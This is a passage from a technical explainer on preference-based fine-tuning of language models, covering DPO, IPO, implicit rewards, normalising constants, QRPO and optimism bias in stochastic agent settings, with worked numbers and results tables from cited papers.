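They argue that rewards should be bounded, because the critic, a network that predicts future reward, has a hard time learning from extreme values. The log-sigmoid has an upper limit but no lower one, so a response that scores 10 below the reference answer still receives a reward of about −10. The table below gives illustrative figures for how much each reward multiplies a response's odds at β = 1 when its chance of beating the reference answer improves.

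| Improvement | Raw score | log σ | σ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 to 0.1 | 11 | 10 | 1.09 |
| 0.5 to 0.9 | 9 | 1.8 | 1.49 |
| 0.99 to 0.999 | 10.1 | 1.01 | 1.01 |

The comparison was not quite fair to the log-sigmoid. Fu and colleagues used a single penalty weight of 0.005, whereas Wang and colleagues tried many and compared models at equal distances from the starting model. At 0.005, the log-sigmoid loses most of the gentleness that motivated it. Training then favors each response in proportion to its probability of winning 200 comparisons in a row, so raising that probability for a single comparison from 0.9 to 0.99 multiplies the response's odds by about 190 million.

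Even so, the plain sigmoid, the reward that performed best, has no Bayesian reading. It is a real probability, the reward model's estimate of the chance that a response beats the reference answer, but the objective exponentiates it, which is not the same as conditioning on a win. Fu and colleagues report that the sigmoid mainly keeps training stable for longer and does little for the best checkpoint. They also report that it helped less with GRPO and that Qwen3-4B hardly needed it.

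### Direct Preference Optimization

The freedom in C(x) has one very useful consequence, which is that comparisons never require the intractable sum Z(x). Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, used this to train on preferences without a separate reward model. They began with the rearranged formula for the tilted distribution:

r(x,y) = β · log[π*(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)] + β · log Z(x).

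The last term depends only on the prompt, so it is just another C(x). In the difference between two rewards it cancels, and the Bradley–Terry model becomes

P(y₁ beats y₂) = σ(β · log[π*(y₁|x)/π_ref(y₁|x)] − β · log[π*(y₂|x)/π_ref(y₂|x)]).

We can check this with the earlier example of responses A, B and C. At β = 1, tilting changed A's probability from 0.6 to 0.439 and C's from 0.1 to 0.199. The logarithms of the ratios of new to old probability are −0.312 for A and 0.688 for C, while their rewards were 0 and 1. Each logarithm is lower than the reward by log Z = 0.312, so the difference between C and A is 1 whether we use the logarithms or the rewards, and C beats A with probability 0.73.

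Everything on the right-hand side is a probability that a language model can report. Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) therefore puts the model in training, π, in place of π* and minimises the usual loss on the recorded comparisons, with y_w as the winner and y_l as the loser:

loss = −log σ(β · log[π(y_w|x)/π_ref(y_w|x)] − β · log[π(y_l|x)/π_ref(y_l|x)]).

Each DPO step raises the log-probability of the winner and lowers that of the loser. The size of the step is proportional to the probability that the model's implicit rewards give to the loser winning, so the step is larger when the model is more wrong. This probability is 0.5 at the start and falls to 0.1 once the winner's implicit reward exceeds the loser's by 2.2. Rafailov and colleagues found that without this weighting the model could degenerate. In their tests on models with up to 6 billion parameters, DPO matched or beat reinforcement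 learning on controlling sentiment, summarising and dialogue. Fu and colleagues also found DPO highly effective on preference data.

A developer using DPO cannot transform the reward, for example with a log-sigmoid, because DPO has no explicit reward. Its solution therefore tilts the reference policy by the raw score. What we can infer about a single response from its implicit reward is a separate problem.

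### A response that always wins

Under the Bradley–Terry model, a response that always beats another needs an infinitely higher score. The loss on a comparison is 0.69 when the scores are equal, 0.11 when the gap is 2.2 and 0.01 when it is 4.6. It keeps falling as the gap widens but never reaches zero. Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024) point out in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences* that when one response always wins, the best model never produces the losing one, however large the penalty weight β is, because an infinite gap divided by β is still infinite.

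People rarely all prefer the same response, but a small sample of them often does. If 80 per cent of people prefer A, three annotators will all choose A about half the time. With a single annotation per pair, every recorded preference is 0 or 1, so its log-odds are infinite. A separate reward model reduces this problem because regularisation and imperfect fitting keep its scores finite. DPO lacks this protection because it doesn't train a separate reward model. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues showed this with three responses and one comparison per pair, in which the first beat the other two and the second beat the third. DPO put all the probability on the first response at every β they tried.

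The proposed remedy, IPO, replaces the log-odds with the preference probability itself. The reward of a response is the chance that a random annotator prefers it to a random competitor drawn from a distribution μ. This reward lies between 0 and 1, so tilting can never multiply the odds between two responses by more than exp(1/β). Suppose there are two responses, each with probability 0.5 under both the reference model and μ, and annotators always prefer the first to the second. Half the time, a response is compared with a copy of itself and has a 0.5 chance of being preferred, so the rewards are 0.75 and 0.25. A model trained with IPO then produces the first response with probability σ(0.5/β), which is 0.51 at β = 10, 0.62 at β = 1 and 0.993 at β = 0.1, so the developer can again use β to control how far the model moves from the reference.

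In practice, IPO trains on pairs as DPO does, but with a squared error. It pushes the quantity

log[π(y_w|x)/π_ref(y_w|x)] − log[π(y_l|x)/π_ref(y_l|x)]

towards 1/(2β). Overshooting this target costs as much as falling short, so the gap stops growing.

The IPO reward is a real success probability, but of a different event for each μ. If a response beats weak competitors 95 per cent of the time and strong ones 30 per cent of the time, its reward is high or low depending on which competitors developers collected. *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* (2026) studies this dependence using an explicit formula for the IPO solution that separates the influence of the competitors from that of the reference model. The dependence matters especially when developers train repeatedly on a model's own outputs, since each round can change the competitors. Log-odds scores have the advantage that, if the Bradley–Terry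 model holds, changing the competitors only adds the same constant to every score.

IPO also leaves the model partly unconstrained. *Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling* (2023) objects that the loss fixes the ratio between two responses' probabilities but not how far either moves from the reference model. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues acknowledge the gap in an appendix. If a third response never appears in the data, a model that gives it 1 per cent of the probability and a model that gives it 99 per cent can have the same loss. Their uniqueness proof assumes that the data cover every response the reference model could produce, which no dataset for a language model does.

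### Raters who disagree

Even with unlimited comparisons, one score per response may be the wrong summary of people's preferences. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) studies cases where choices depend on information the reward model isn't given, such as who the annotator was. In its example, a company trains a college admissions chatbot on feedback from its customers. Most of them are well off and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US grant for low-income students, so the chatbot learns to leave it out.

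Suppose, as an invented example, that mentioning the grant benefits the 20 per cent of users who are poor by 10 and harms the others by 1. The average benefit is 1.2, so the chatbot should mention it. But 80 per cent of annotators vote against mentioning it, so mentioning it scores −1.39 relative to leaving it out. At β = 0.1, tilting divides the odds of a mention by about a million.

No analysis of the votes could fix this. If the grant information were worth only 1 to poor users, the average benefit would be −0.6, but the votes would be the same. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove more generally that no method can always recover the ranking by average utility from comparisons, even with unlimited data. The Bradley–Terry fit instead recovers the ranking by Borda count, a voting rule that ranks each option by its average chance of beating the others. The two rankings agree when the hidden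 influences act like random noise of the same kind on every response. They can disagree even when a majority always favours the option with the higher average utility. Because the fit works like an election, annotators may also gain by misreporting their preferences.

With two responses, A and B, the difference between their scores is still the log-odds that a randomly chosen annotator prefers A to B. With more responses, pooling annotators can break the Bradley–Terry rule that the odds of preferring A to C equal the odds of preferring A to B times the odds of preferring B to C. Suppose half the annotators prefer A to B and B to C with odds of nine to one, and the other half choose at random. Each group fits the Bradley–Terry model. Together they prefer A to B 70 per cent of the time and B to C 70 per cent of the time, so the model predicts that they prefer A to C 84 per cent of the time.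 The actual figure is 74 per cent, so no set of three scores can match all three percentages.

Siththaranjan and colleagues propose that the reward model output a distribution of scores for each response, with a wide distribution where annotators disagree. They tested this on the same kind of Anthropic data that Wang and colleagues used, with the helpfulness and harmlessness labels mixed. They checked how often each reward model scored a jailbroken response, in which a chatbot gives in to a harmful request, above a safe one. They also checked how often it picked the response that people had found more helpful.

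| Reward model | Training labels | Prefers the jailbroken response | Picks the more helpful response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single score | Helpfulness | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Single score | Harmlessness | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Single score | Both | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Distribution | Both | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Distribution, lowest 1 per cent | Both | 13.4% | 66.2% |

Learning a distribution helped only when the researchers also judged each response by the low end of its range. This penalises responses that score well under one group of labels and badly under the other. The approach resembles the logical AND, but it works even when nobody recorded what each annotator was judging. The researchers tested only the reward models' choices and did not use the models to train a chatbot.

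*Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) argues that Bradley–Terry scores are relative and uncalibrated, with no threshold above which a response is acceptable. Its reward model gives each response a probability for every rating on a fixed scale, so a distribution with two peaks can represent annotators who split into two groups. The Bradley–Terry model is the special case in which every response's distribution has the same single-peaked shape. Training also uses labels of "good", "normal" or "bad" on some responses to anchor the scale, which supply the information about C(x) that comparisons lack.

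The 32-billion-parameter version averaged 74.2 per cent across four benchmarks, compared with 71.3 per cent for GPT-4o. Adding the quality labels left the average almost unchanged at 73.9 per cent. These benchmarks mostly measure correct ranking, which does not depend on C(x), so they are a poor test of whether a "good" rating means the same thing on a cooking question as on a tax question.

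## Normalising constants and what an implicit reward cannot say

Z(x) cancels in DPO's comparisons, but not when someone uses the implicit reward to score a single response, for example to let a trained model judge its own answers. The implicit reward is

r̂(x,y) = β · log[π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)],

where π is the trained model. Dividing by β, exponentiating and averaging over the reference model's responses gives

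E_ref[exp(r̂/β)] = Σ_y π_ref(y|x) · π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x) = Σ_y π(y|x) = 1.

Unlike an ordinary reward, which can take any values, an implicit reward must satisfy this equation on every prompt, whatever data or loss produced the model, because the model's probabilities sum to one. Raising one response's implicit reward therefore always means lowering another's. *Noise Contrastive Alignment of Language Models with Explicit Rewards* (Chen, He and colleagues, 2024) calls such a reward "self-normalized". In the earlier example with β = 1, the implicit rewards of A, B and C are −0.312, 0.188 and 0.688, and 0.6 · 0.732 + 0.3 · 1.207 + 0.1 · 1.990 = 1.

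### Correct answers score by their rarity

Suppose the trained model is exactly the posterior for some event O, such as a verifier accepting the response. Then π(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · p(O|x,y)/p(O|x), so

r̂/β = log p(O|x,y) − log p(O|x).

The first term is the one needed to judge a single response, while the second depends only on the reference model's success rate on the prompt. If the verifier is exact, a correct answer has p(O|x,y) = 1, so its score is −log p(O|x). A correct answer therefore scores 0.69 on a prompt that the reference model solves half the time and 4.6 on one that it solves 1 per cent of the time, although both answers are certain to be correct. With a noisy verifier, a response with only an even chance of acceptance on the harder prompt scores 3.9, far above the 0.69 for a response certain to be accepted on the easier prompt.

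The implicit reward therefore measures how much better a response is than the reference model's usual attempts at the same prompt. It ranks responses within a prompt correctly, but no single threshold separates likely successes from likely failures across prompts. To get the success probability, a developer has to multiply exp(r̂/β) by p(O|x), and estimating p(O|x) requires new samples from the reference model and a verifier to check them.

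Training on a 0/1 reward with a small β has nearly the same effect. *Approximation of Log-Partition Function in Policy Mirror Descent Induces Implicit Regularization* (2026) studies training that takes repeated penalised steps, each starting from the current model. As β goes to zero, a step multiplies the probability of a correct answer by 1/p, where p is the current success rate. This remains true if the developer replaces β · log Z(x) with the mean reward, which is much easier to estimate. The replacement mostly affects wrong answers. With p = 0.1 and β = 0.02, a wrong answer keeps about 0.7 per cent of its probability under the approximation and practically none under the exact update.

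### High scores have to be rare

By Markov's inequality, a non-negative quantity with an average of 1 can reach 100 at most 1 per cent of the time. Since exp(r̂/β) is such a quantity, for any score a,

P_ref(r̂ ≥ a) ≤ exp(−a/β).

This matters when someone reads an implicit reward as log-odds. In *Free Process Rewards Without Process Labels*, Yuan, Li and colleagues (2024) trained one of their reward models by fitting the sigmoid of the implicit reward to labels of correct and incorrect solutions, with β = 0.05. Read as log-odds, a score of 1 would mean a 73 per cent chance of being correct. But with that β, at most exp(−20) of the reference model's responses, about two in a billion, can score 1 or more.

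We can also bound the average sigmoid of r̂ over the reference model's correct responses. Let u = exp(r̂/β), so that the sigmoid of r̂ is u^β/(1 + u^β). When β is at most 1, this is a concave function of u, so its average over the correct responses is at most its value at their average u. If a fraction p of the reference model's responses are correct, their average u is at most 1/p, because u is positive and averages 1 over all responses. The average sigmoid of a correct response is therefore at most 1/(1 + p^β).

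| Reference model's success rate | Limit at β = 1 | Limit at β = 0.1 | Limit at β = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.667 | 0.517 | 0.509 |
| 10% | 0.909 | 0.557 | 0.529 |
| 1% | 0.990 | 0.613 | 0.557 |

A calibrated judge that recognised correct answers would give them values near 1. By the same argument, the sigmoid averages at most 0.5 over all responses, right and wrong. Calibrated probabilities must average to the success rate, so the sigmoid is miscalibrated on every prompt that the reference model solves more than half the time.

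A model can still fit its training data under this bound, because the bound limits probability and not the number of responses. Yuan and colleagues had eight solutions to each of about 33,000 mathematics prompts. At β = 0.05, a response scores 1 if training has multiplied its probability by exp(20), or about 485 million. The 300-token response from the opening section, with a probability of two in a hundred trillion, would rise to about one in 100,000. Eight such responses would together take up less than a ten-thousandth of the model's total probability. But the model cannot raise the probability of every correct response the reference model might have produced instead by the same factor, so new correct responses have to score lower on average.

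The scores can also still rank responses correctly, because the constraint limits how high scores can go but not how low. On a prompt with 50 per cent success, correct responses could all score 0.035 and wrong ones −3. The sigmoid would be only 0.51 for the correct responses, but the scores would separate the two groups perfectly. Yuan and colleagues used their scores to pick the best of several candidates, which depends only on the order. The bound does not cover the candidates that came from other models, which may often produce responses that the reference model almost never does.

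### Scores that grow with length

The average of log(π/π_ref) over the trained model's own responses is, by definition, KL(π ‖ π_ref). After any prefix, the next token sampled from the trained model adds to this log-ratio, on average, the divergence between the two models' next-token distributions, which is never negative. The log-ratio therefore tends to rise as a response gets longer, whether or not the response is good.

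*LaSeR* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) measured this on 32 solutions to one problem from AIME 2024, an American mathematics competition. Open-Reasoner-Zero-7B wrote the solutions, and the reference model was Qwen2.5-7B-Base, the model it was trained from using reinforcement learning. The total implicit reward rose with the number of tokens in all 32 solutions, and longer solutions tended to finish with higher totals. Wrong solutions to reasoning problems are usually longer than correct ones, so ranking by implicit reward can favour the wrong ones. One problem and one model are weak evidence for the size of the effect, but its direction matches the derivation's prediction.

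An exact posterior would not have this fault, because every correct answer would score −log p(O|x) regardless of length. On a prompt with a 1 per cent success rate, the total would be 4.6 whether the answer had 500 tokens or 5,000. If the total keeps growing in proportion to length, training must also have changed things that don't affect correctness, such as phrasing.

The verifier's rewards, 1 for correct and 0 for wrong, break the constraint if they are used directly as targets for the implicit reward. With 50 per cent success and β = 0.05, the exponentials would average about 240 million instead of 1. Yang and colleagues warn that ignoring Z(x) in this way makes the model worse at generating answers.

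Their method scores a single token. After the model finishes a solution, they take the probability it gives to an unused special token coming next, and train β · log(π/π_ref) for that token towards the verifier's reward. The reference model gives the token a probability of about exp(−23), or one in ten billion. At β = 0.1, a reward of 1 requires a probability of exp(−13), or two in a million. This takes so little probability from other tokens that the normalising constant is 1 to within a few parts in a million. At β = 0.05, the token would need a probability of 5 per cent, and they found that values of β this small can harm the model's reasoning.

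This score does have a probabilistic meaning across prompts. A squared error is smallest when the prediction equals the average label, so the score estimates the chance that the solution is correct. Because Yang and colleagues give correct and wrong solutions equal total weight in training, this is the chance if the two were equally common. On five mathematics benchmarks, Open-Reasoner-Zero-7B averaged an F1 score of 77.6 when judging its own solutions, compared with 38.8 after GRPO alone, where the model was prompted to judge them. F1 here is the harmonic mean of the accuracies on correct and on wrong solutions. A reward model with 72 billion parameters scored 76.8 on the same solutions. The method worked less well on general reasoning questions, where F1 stayed between 65 and 70 during training.

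### Turning rewards into ranks

Z(x) is a sum over every possible response. Grouping responses with equal rewards turns it into the average of exp(r/β) over the distribution of rewards for the reference model's responses to the prompt. This average is the moment generating function of r, evaluated at 1/β, which has a known formula for many common distributions. If rewards are normal with mean μ and standard deviation s, then log Z(x) = μ/β + s²/(2β²).

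*Quantile Reward Policy Optimization* (Matrenok, Moalla and Gulcehre, 2025) uses this to show why estimating Z(x) by sampling is impractical. With s = 1 and β = 0.1, the average depends mainly on rewards about ten standard deviations above the mean, which occur in roughly one in 10²³ responses from the reference model. By the paper's calculation, a usable estimate would need about 10⁴⁰ samples.

Their method, QRPO, changes the reward so that its distribution is known in advance. It replaces r(x,y) with the quantile q(x,y), the fraction of the reference model's responses to x that score no higher than y. When rewards are continuous, q is uniform between 0 and 1 on every prompt, because 30 per cent of responses fall in the lowest 30 per cent by definition. The normalising constant is then

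Z = ∫ exp(q/β) dq = β · (exp(1/β) − 1), with q running from 0 to 1.

The normalising constant Z is the same for all prompts, so training can use one response at a time, with a squared error that pushes β · log[π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)] towards q − β · log Z.

According to the formula, training should raise a response's probability only if q exceeds β · log Z, which is 0.77 at β = 0.1 and 0.95 at β = 0.01. In one dataset of paired responses, the better ones had an average quantile of about 0.91 and the worse ones about 0.45. Consistent with these thresholds, the trained model's probabilities rose for the better responses and fell for the worse ones at β = 0.1, and fell for both at β = 0.01 and below.

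The quantile q is also a real probability, the chance that a response scores at least as high as a fresh one from the reference model. Conditioning on that event would require log q as the reward. The tilting factor would be q^(1/β), the chance of matching or beating 1/β independent reference responses, and Z would be β/(1+β) on every prompt. The result is the distribution of the best of 1/β + 1 samples. For small β, q and log q give almost the same model as rewards, since log q is close to q − 1 when q is near 1. In preliminary experiments, Matrenok and colleagues found that log q did slightly worse than q.

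They compared QRPO with three other methods, training 225 models with each. REBEL fits differences in log-ratios to differences in reward, and SimPO averages log-probabilities over a response's length. The first four columns give length-corrected win rates on AlpacaEval 2, in per cent, for two models of 7 to 8 billion parameters and two datasets. The last column gives the percentage of tests passed on LeetCode programming problems.

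| Method | Llama, Magpie-Air | Llama, UltraFeedback | Mistral, Magpie-Air | Mistral, UltraFeedback | LeetCode |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 47.7 | 39.4 | 42.1 | 38.8 | 30.2 |
| REBEL | 46.3 | 39.5 | 40.7 | 31.5 | 26.1 |
| SimPO | 49.2 | 47.0 | 44.0 | 38.8 | 22.3 |
| QRPO | 50.6 | 49.8 | 44.4 | 38.8 | 32.7 |

QRPO did best with Llama and about as well as SimPO with Mistral. It is less clear that the exact constant was the reason. The best chat results came at β = 0.0003, where only the top 0.24 per cent of responses should become more likely. Matrenok and colleagues estimated quantiles for their chat models from just one or three reference responses per prompt, far too few to identify that group. They acknowledge that at this β nearly every update lowers a response's probability, and that the gains depend on where the model's generalisation moves the lost probability.

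Ranks also discard absolute quality. If all the responses to a prompt are terrible, the best of them still has a quantile near 1. With a yes-or-no verifier, q is 1 for a correct response and 1 − p for a wrong one, where p is the success rate. On a prompt with 1 per cent success the gap is only 0.01, so at β = 0.1 tilting multiplies the odds of a correct answer by just 1.1. The normalising constant also depends on the prompt again with such a verifier, although a developer can estimate it by counting successes.

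### Learning the missing constant

A developer who wants to keep the original reward can try to learn the constant instead. Chen and colleagues do this by having the model guess where a response came from. Suppose a response is equally likely to come from the tilted distribution π* or from the reference model. By Bayes' rule, the probability that it came from the tilted distribution is

π*(y|x)/(π*(y|x) + π_ref(y|x)) = σ(log[π*(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)]).

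So the sigmoid of a log-ratio is a calibrated probability of the response's origin, not of its quality. In the example with A, B and C, it is 0.67 for C and 0.42 for A. A model that predicts this probability perfectly has learned the log-ratio r/β − log Z(x), including the constant. DPO's loss depends only on differences between log-ratios, so the probabilities of the preferred and rejected responses can fall together during training, and they often do. Chen and colleagues' loss, NCA, prevented this for preferred responses. In practice, however, they multiply the log-ratio by an adjustable coefficient, and the sigmoid is exactly the probability of origin only when that coefficient is 1.

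In their main test on a 7-billion-parameter model, NCA's responses beat DPO's 59.4 per cent of the time. A related method that uses the same scored responses but learns only relative scores beat DPO 56.9 per cent of the time, so most of the gain probably came from using several scored responses per prompt. They report that NCA's advantage over DPO was larger in mathematics and coding.

A simpler correction is to subtract a number δ from the implicit reward before applying the sigmoid. In *Binary Classifier Optimization for Large Language Model Alignment*, Jung, Han and colleagues (2024) set δ halfway between the average implicit rewards of responses that users liked and disliked, and update it during training. They chose the midpoint because it brings the classifier's loss closest to DPO's, and it also raises the upper limit on the sigmoid. If correct responses score 0.035 and wrong ones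 −3, δ is about −1.5 and the sigmoids become 0.82 and 0.18. In their tests of two models on two preference datasets, the shift raised win rates considerably over a plain classifier and beat DPO in two of the four cases.

Because δ has the same value for every prompt, it cannot correct for differences in difficulty between prompts, though a separate shift for each prompt could. If we treat any set of log-odds as a reward and subtract β · log Z(x), where Z(x) is their average exponential, the result satisfies the constraint.

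*FlowRL* (2025) learns a normalising constant Z(x) for each prompt. A small network estimates log Z(x) from the average of the language model's final hidden states over the prompt's tokens. Training then minimises the square of log Z(x) + log(π/π_ref) − r/β. *GFlowRL* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) found that this network contributed little. Replacing its output with random numbers gave an average accuracy of 36.2 per cent, against 35.6 per cent with the learned constant. In FlowRL's training logs, the size of the gradient exceeded a million at 55 of 421 steps, while with GRPO it stayed below 6.2.

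When responses are sampled from the model being trained, ∇ log π averages to zero, so adding the wrong constant to the squared term makes the updates noisier but does not change their average direction. With a fixed dataset, this average is generally not zero, so a wrong constant biases the updates. Liu and colleagues replace the network with an average over the responses already sampled for each prompt. At 14 billion parameters, their model's rating on Codeforces, a competitive programming site, was 144 points higher than FlowRL's.

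A learned constant can be useful for other purposes, because it contains the prompt's difficulty. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Normalization*, use the model from just before each update as the reference model. For a 0/1 reward, the constant that best fits the current model then satisfies

p(x) = β · log Z(x) − β · KL(π_old ‖ π),

where p(x) is the success rate of π_old, the model before the update. The last term stayed below 0.004 in their training run, so β · log Z(x) is a nearly free estimate of the success rate. They use it to choose prompts with success rates near 50 per cent, and to replay correct answers to prompts where the estimate was wrong. On AIME problems this improved average pass@1 by up to 29 per cent over GRPO and 40 per cent over FlowRL. The estimate works only because the constant follows the current model. For the fully tilted distribution, with p(x) = 0.5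 and β = 0.1, β · log Z(x) would be 0.93.

### Averaging over length

The most direct response to length bias is to divide the log-ratio by the number of tokens, |y|. Liu and colleagues do this to stop long responses from dominating the loss, and acknowledge that their proof that training aims at the tilted distribution applies only without the division. Suppose the average log-ratio per token reaches r/β − c(x), where c(x) is a constant for the prompt. Then

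π(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp(|y| · [r(x,y)/β − c(x)]).

The factor that should be a likelihood now depends on response length. If two responses have equal rewards and r/β − c(x) is 0.01, one of 1,000 tokens becomes 22,000 times as likely and one of 2,000 tokens becomes 485 million times as likely. Liu and colleagues argue that the effect disappears when responses have similar lengths. The formula does then become a tilted distribution again, but with the reward multiplied by the shared length, so responses of 1,000 tokens are tilted as if β were a thousand times smaller.

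Averaging over tokens can also distort a correct score. Under an exact posterior, two correct answers to a prompt with a 1 per cent success rate both score 4.6. Per token, a 500-token answer scores 0.0092 and a 2,000-token answer scores 0.0023, so the longer answer looks worse only because of its length.

Averaging over length does not reliably remove the bias either. Matrenok and colleagues plotted the implicit rewards of their best Llama models against response length. SimPO, which averages over length, wrote shorter responses than DPO, but its implicit reward rose just as steeply with length. QRPO and REBEL showed no such trend, although neither averages over length. Both learned directly from the scores of a reward model that its developers had trained to resist length bias, while DPO and SimPO learned only from which of two responses had scored higher. Matrenok and colleagues suspect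 that converting scores to preferences brings the bias back.

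## Optimism when outcomes are partly random

When a model answers in a single turn, its own tokens determine the response. But an agent that searches the web or asks a user a question cannot predict with certainty what will come back. When outcomes are partly random, conditioning on optimality and maximising the standard objective give different policies, and the difference can be drastic.

### How luck enters the calculation

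In Levine's model, the message m_t(s,a) is the probability that every step from t onwards is optimal after action a in state s. If the next state s′ is random, the message has to average over it:

m_t(s,a) = exp(r(s,a)) · E[m_{t+1}(s′)].

Taking logarithms as before, with Q for the value of an action and V for the value of a state, gives

Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + log E[exp(V(s′))].

When an action has only one possible next state, the logarithm cancels the exponential, which gives the earlier equation. If several next states are possible, the best outcomes dominate the average. Levine calls the resulting values optimistic and warns that an agent acting on them will seek risk.

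Suppose that β = 1 and the reference policy chooses each of two actions half the time. The safe action always gives a reward of −3. The risky action gives 0 with probability 0.1 and −10 otherwise, for an average of −9. The safe action's message is exp(−3), or 0.050, and the risky action's message is 0.1 · exp(0) + 0.9 · exp(−10), or 0.100. The risky action therefore has a posterior probability of 67 per cent, although its average reward is six points lower.

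Conditioning on success also alters the assumed behavior of the world, since Bayes' rule applies to the next state as much as to the action:

p(s′ | s, a, success) = p(s′|s,a) · m_{t+1}(s′) / E[m_{t+1}(s′)].

The risky action's good outcome has a true probability of 0.1, but conditioning on success raises this to 0.9996. The posterior therefore describes an agent that takes the risky action and almost always gets the good outcome.

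The identity for soft values explains where the high value comes from. Applied to the next state, it says that

log E[exp(V(s′))] = max over q of {E_q[V(s′)] − KL(q ‖ p)},

where p is the true distribution of next states and q is any other. The calculation values an action as if the agent could also choose the odds, at a price. Turning a 10 per cent chance into a near certainty costs log 10, or 2.3 points, and saves 9. The risky action is then worth −2.3, which beats −3, but no real agent can buy luck at that price or any other.

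Lowering the temperature β makes the optimism worse. At β = 10, the posterior probability of the risky action is 37 per cent, close to the 35 per cent that average rewards would justify. At β = 0.1, the odds in favour of the risky action are about a trillion to one. For large β, the excess value is roughly the variance of the outcome divided by 2β. Developers usually lower β to make a model follow the reward more closely, but when outcomes are random, this shifts the posterior towards the action with the best possible outcome.

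### Holding the world fixed

Levine's repair is to let only the policy vary. We look for the distribution over trajectories that comes closest to the posterior, among those in which the world behaves as it really does. The world's probabilities then cancel out of the divergence, and working backwards from the last step gives

Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + E[V(s′)].

V is still a soft maximum over actions, because the agent does choose its actions. In the illustration, the safe action is now worth −3 and the other −9, so the policy picks the safe one 99.8 per cent of the time.

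This policy also maximises the standard objective. Two agents in the same world differ only in how they choose actions, so the probabilities of the world's outcomes cancel out of the KL penalty. In *Building Math Agents with Multi-Turn Iterative Preference Learning*, Xiong, Shi and colleagues (2024) derive the same equations for a language model that uses tools, with the reference model as the prior. Ordinary reinforcement learning therefore has no built-in optimism, as long as the agent trains on real outcomes and the developer penalises only the agent's choices.

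The exact equivalence with Bayesian inference fails when outcomes are partly random. The objective still equals β · log Z minus β times a divergence from the tilted distribution (the posterior), with both distributions taken over whole trajectories. But the tilted distribution also changes the odds of random outcomes, which a policy can't do, so no policy can match it. In the illustration, log Z is −2.59, while the best attainable score is −3.69. The policy taken from the posterior scores −7.06 under the actual odds, which is worse than the −6 from keeping the reference policy.

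Methods that filter data can bring the optimism back. Suppose a developer records 10,000 attempts by the reference policy, keeps each with probability exp(r), and trains the agent to imitate what remains. The filter keeps about 249 of the 5,000 safe attempts, all 500 of the lucky risky attempts, and almost none of the 4,500 unlucky ones. Two thirds of the training data then show the risky action, nearly always with a good outcome.

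### When the gamble is right

Whether this is an error depends on what the reward measures. If exp(r) is a success probability, a reward of −3 means a 5 per cent chance of success, 0 means certain success and −10 means one chance in 22,000. The risky action then succeeds 10 per cent of the time and the safe one 5 per cent, so the posterior correctly favours the risky action. The formula log E[exp(V)] is the ordinary rule for averaging a probability over cases, written in logs.

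The repaired policy goes wrong in this case. In an average of log-probabilities, the fall from 5 per cent to one in 22,000 counts as more than twice as bad as the fall from certainty to 5 per cent, and someone who cares only about succeeding has no reason to weight the falls this way.

| Policy | Picks the risky action | Average reward | Success rate if exp(r) is a probability |
|---|---|---|---|
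| Reference | 50% | −6.0 | 7.5% |
| Posterior | 67% | −7.0 | 8.3% |
| World held fixed | 0.2% | −3.0 | 5.0% |

The repair cuts the success rate by a third, and the posterior lowers the average reward by a point. The second mistake, optimism bias, is to treat a utility as a log-probability. If −10 stands for a loss of ten million dollars and −3 for a loss of three million, a one-in-ten chance of losing nothing does not make up for a nine-in-ten chance of losing ten million rather than three.

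An algorithm can use an optimistic model of the world without making this mistake. In *Mismatched No More*, Eysenbach, Khazatsky and colleagues (2021) train a policy inside a learned simulation of its environment and treat the total reward, which must be positive, as the probability that a trajectory solves the task. Under their objective, the best simulation makes each trajectory likelier in proportion to its reward. But they also penalize the policy for every transition that the simulation makes likelier than it really is, and they prove that the resulting score never exceeds the logarithm of the true expected return. They contrast this with VMBPO, an earlier method that does not take the logarithm of the reward. VMBPO's objective is an upper bound on expected return, and maximizing it can favor a policy with a slightly lower return and a much higher variance.

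With a yes-or-no verifier, optimistic values avoid the most serious error, which is ranking a worse action above a better one. If the final reward is 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise, the average of exp(r/β) is 1 + p · (exp(1/β) − 1). This rises with p, so optimistic values rank actions in the same order as average rewards do. The error can occur only when there are at least three levels of reward.

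Agent tasks can easily have three reward levels. Suppose an agent earns 1 for finishing a job unaided, 0.8 for finishing it after checking with the user, and 0 for deleting the wrong file. If it guesses without checking, it finishes the job half the time and deletes the wrong file the other half. With β = 0.1 and a reference model that guesses and checks equally often, the posterior puts 79 per cent probability on guessing, while the policy that keeps the world fixed guesses 5 per cent of the time.

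### Models that ask for a high return

Researchers encountered the problem in practice with the Decision Transformer, a 2021 design that learned from recorded behavior. It predicts the next action from the history so far and the return, which is the total reward earned over the rest of the trajectory. To get good behavior, the user specifies a high return. The design has no optimality variable or exponential, but it still conditions actions on an outcome that depends partly on luck.

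Villaflor, Huang and colleagues (2022) named the fault optimism bias in *Addressing Optimism Bias in Sequence Modeling for Reinforcement Learning*. In their smallest example, one action gives +10 or −10 with equal chances and another gives 6 or 4. The second has the better average, 5 against 0, but only the first can return 10, so a model asked for 10 always picks the first.

They then built a driving task in which a car follows another for ten seconds. Half the time the leading car brakes hard at the last possible moment, and half the time it speeds away. The car behind cannot predict which. It earns reward for distance and loses 100 for a crash.

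| Method | Average return | Trials without a crash |
|---|---|---|
| Decision Transformer, asked for the highest return in the data | 28.5 | 50% |
| Plain imitation of the data | 58.0 | 100% |
| Decision Transformer, asked for the best controller's average return | 68.9 | 100% |
| Decision Transformer, target tuned by hand | 73.4 | 100% |
| Separate models of driver and traffic | 78.5 | 100% |

When asked for the highest return, the Decision Transformer crashed every time the leading car braked. The Trajectory Transformer, a related design that searches through predicted trajectories for a good one, also crashed sometimes when the researchers let it search aggressively, because it picked futures in which both cars kept going at full speed. Villaflor and colleagues' own method, the last in the table, predicts several possible futures for each plan and picks the plan whose worst future is best,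 which is more cautious than using the average.

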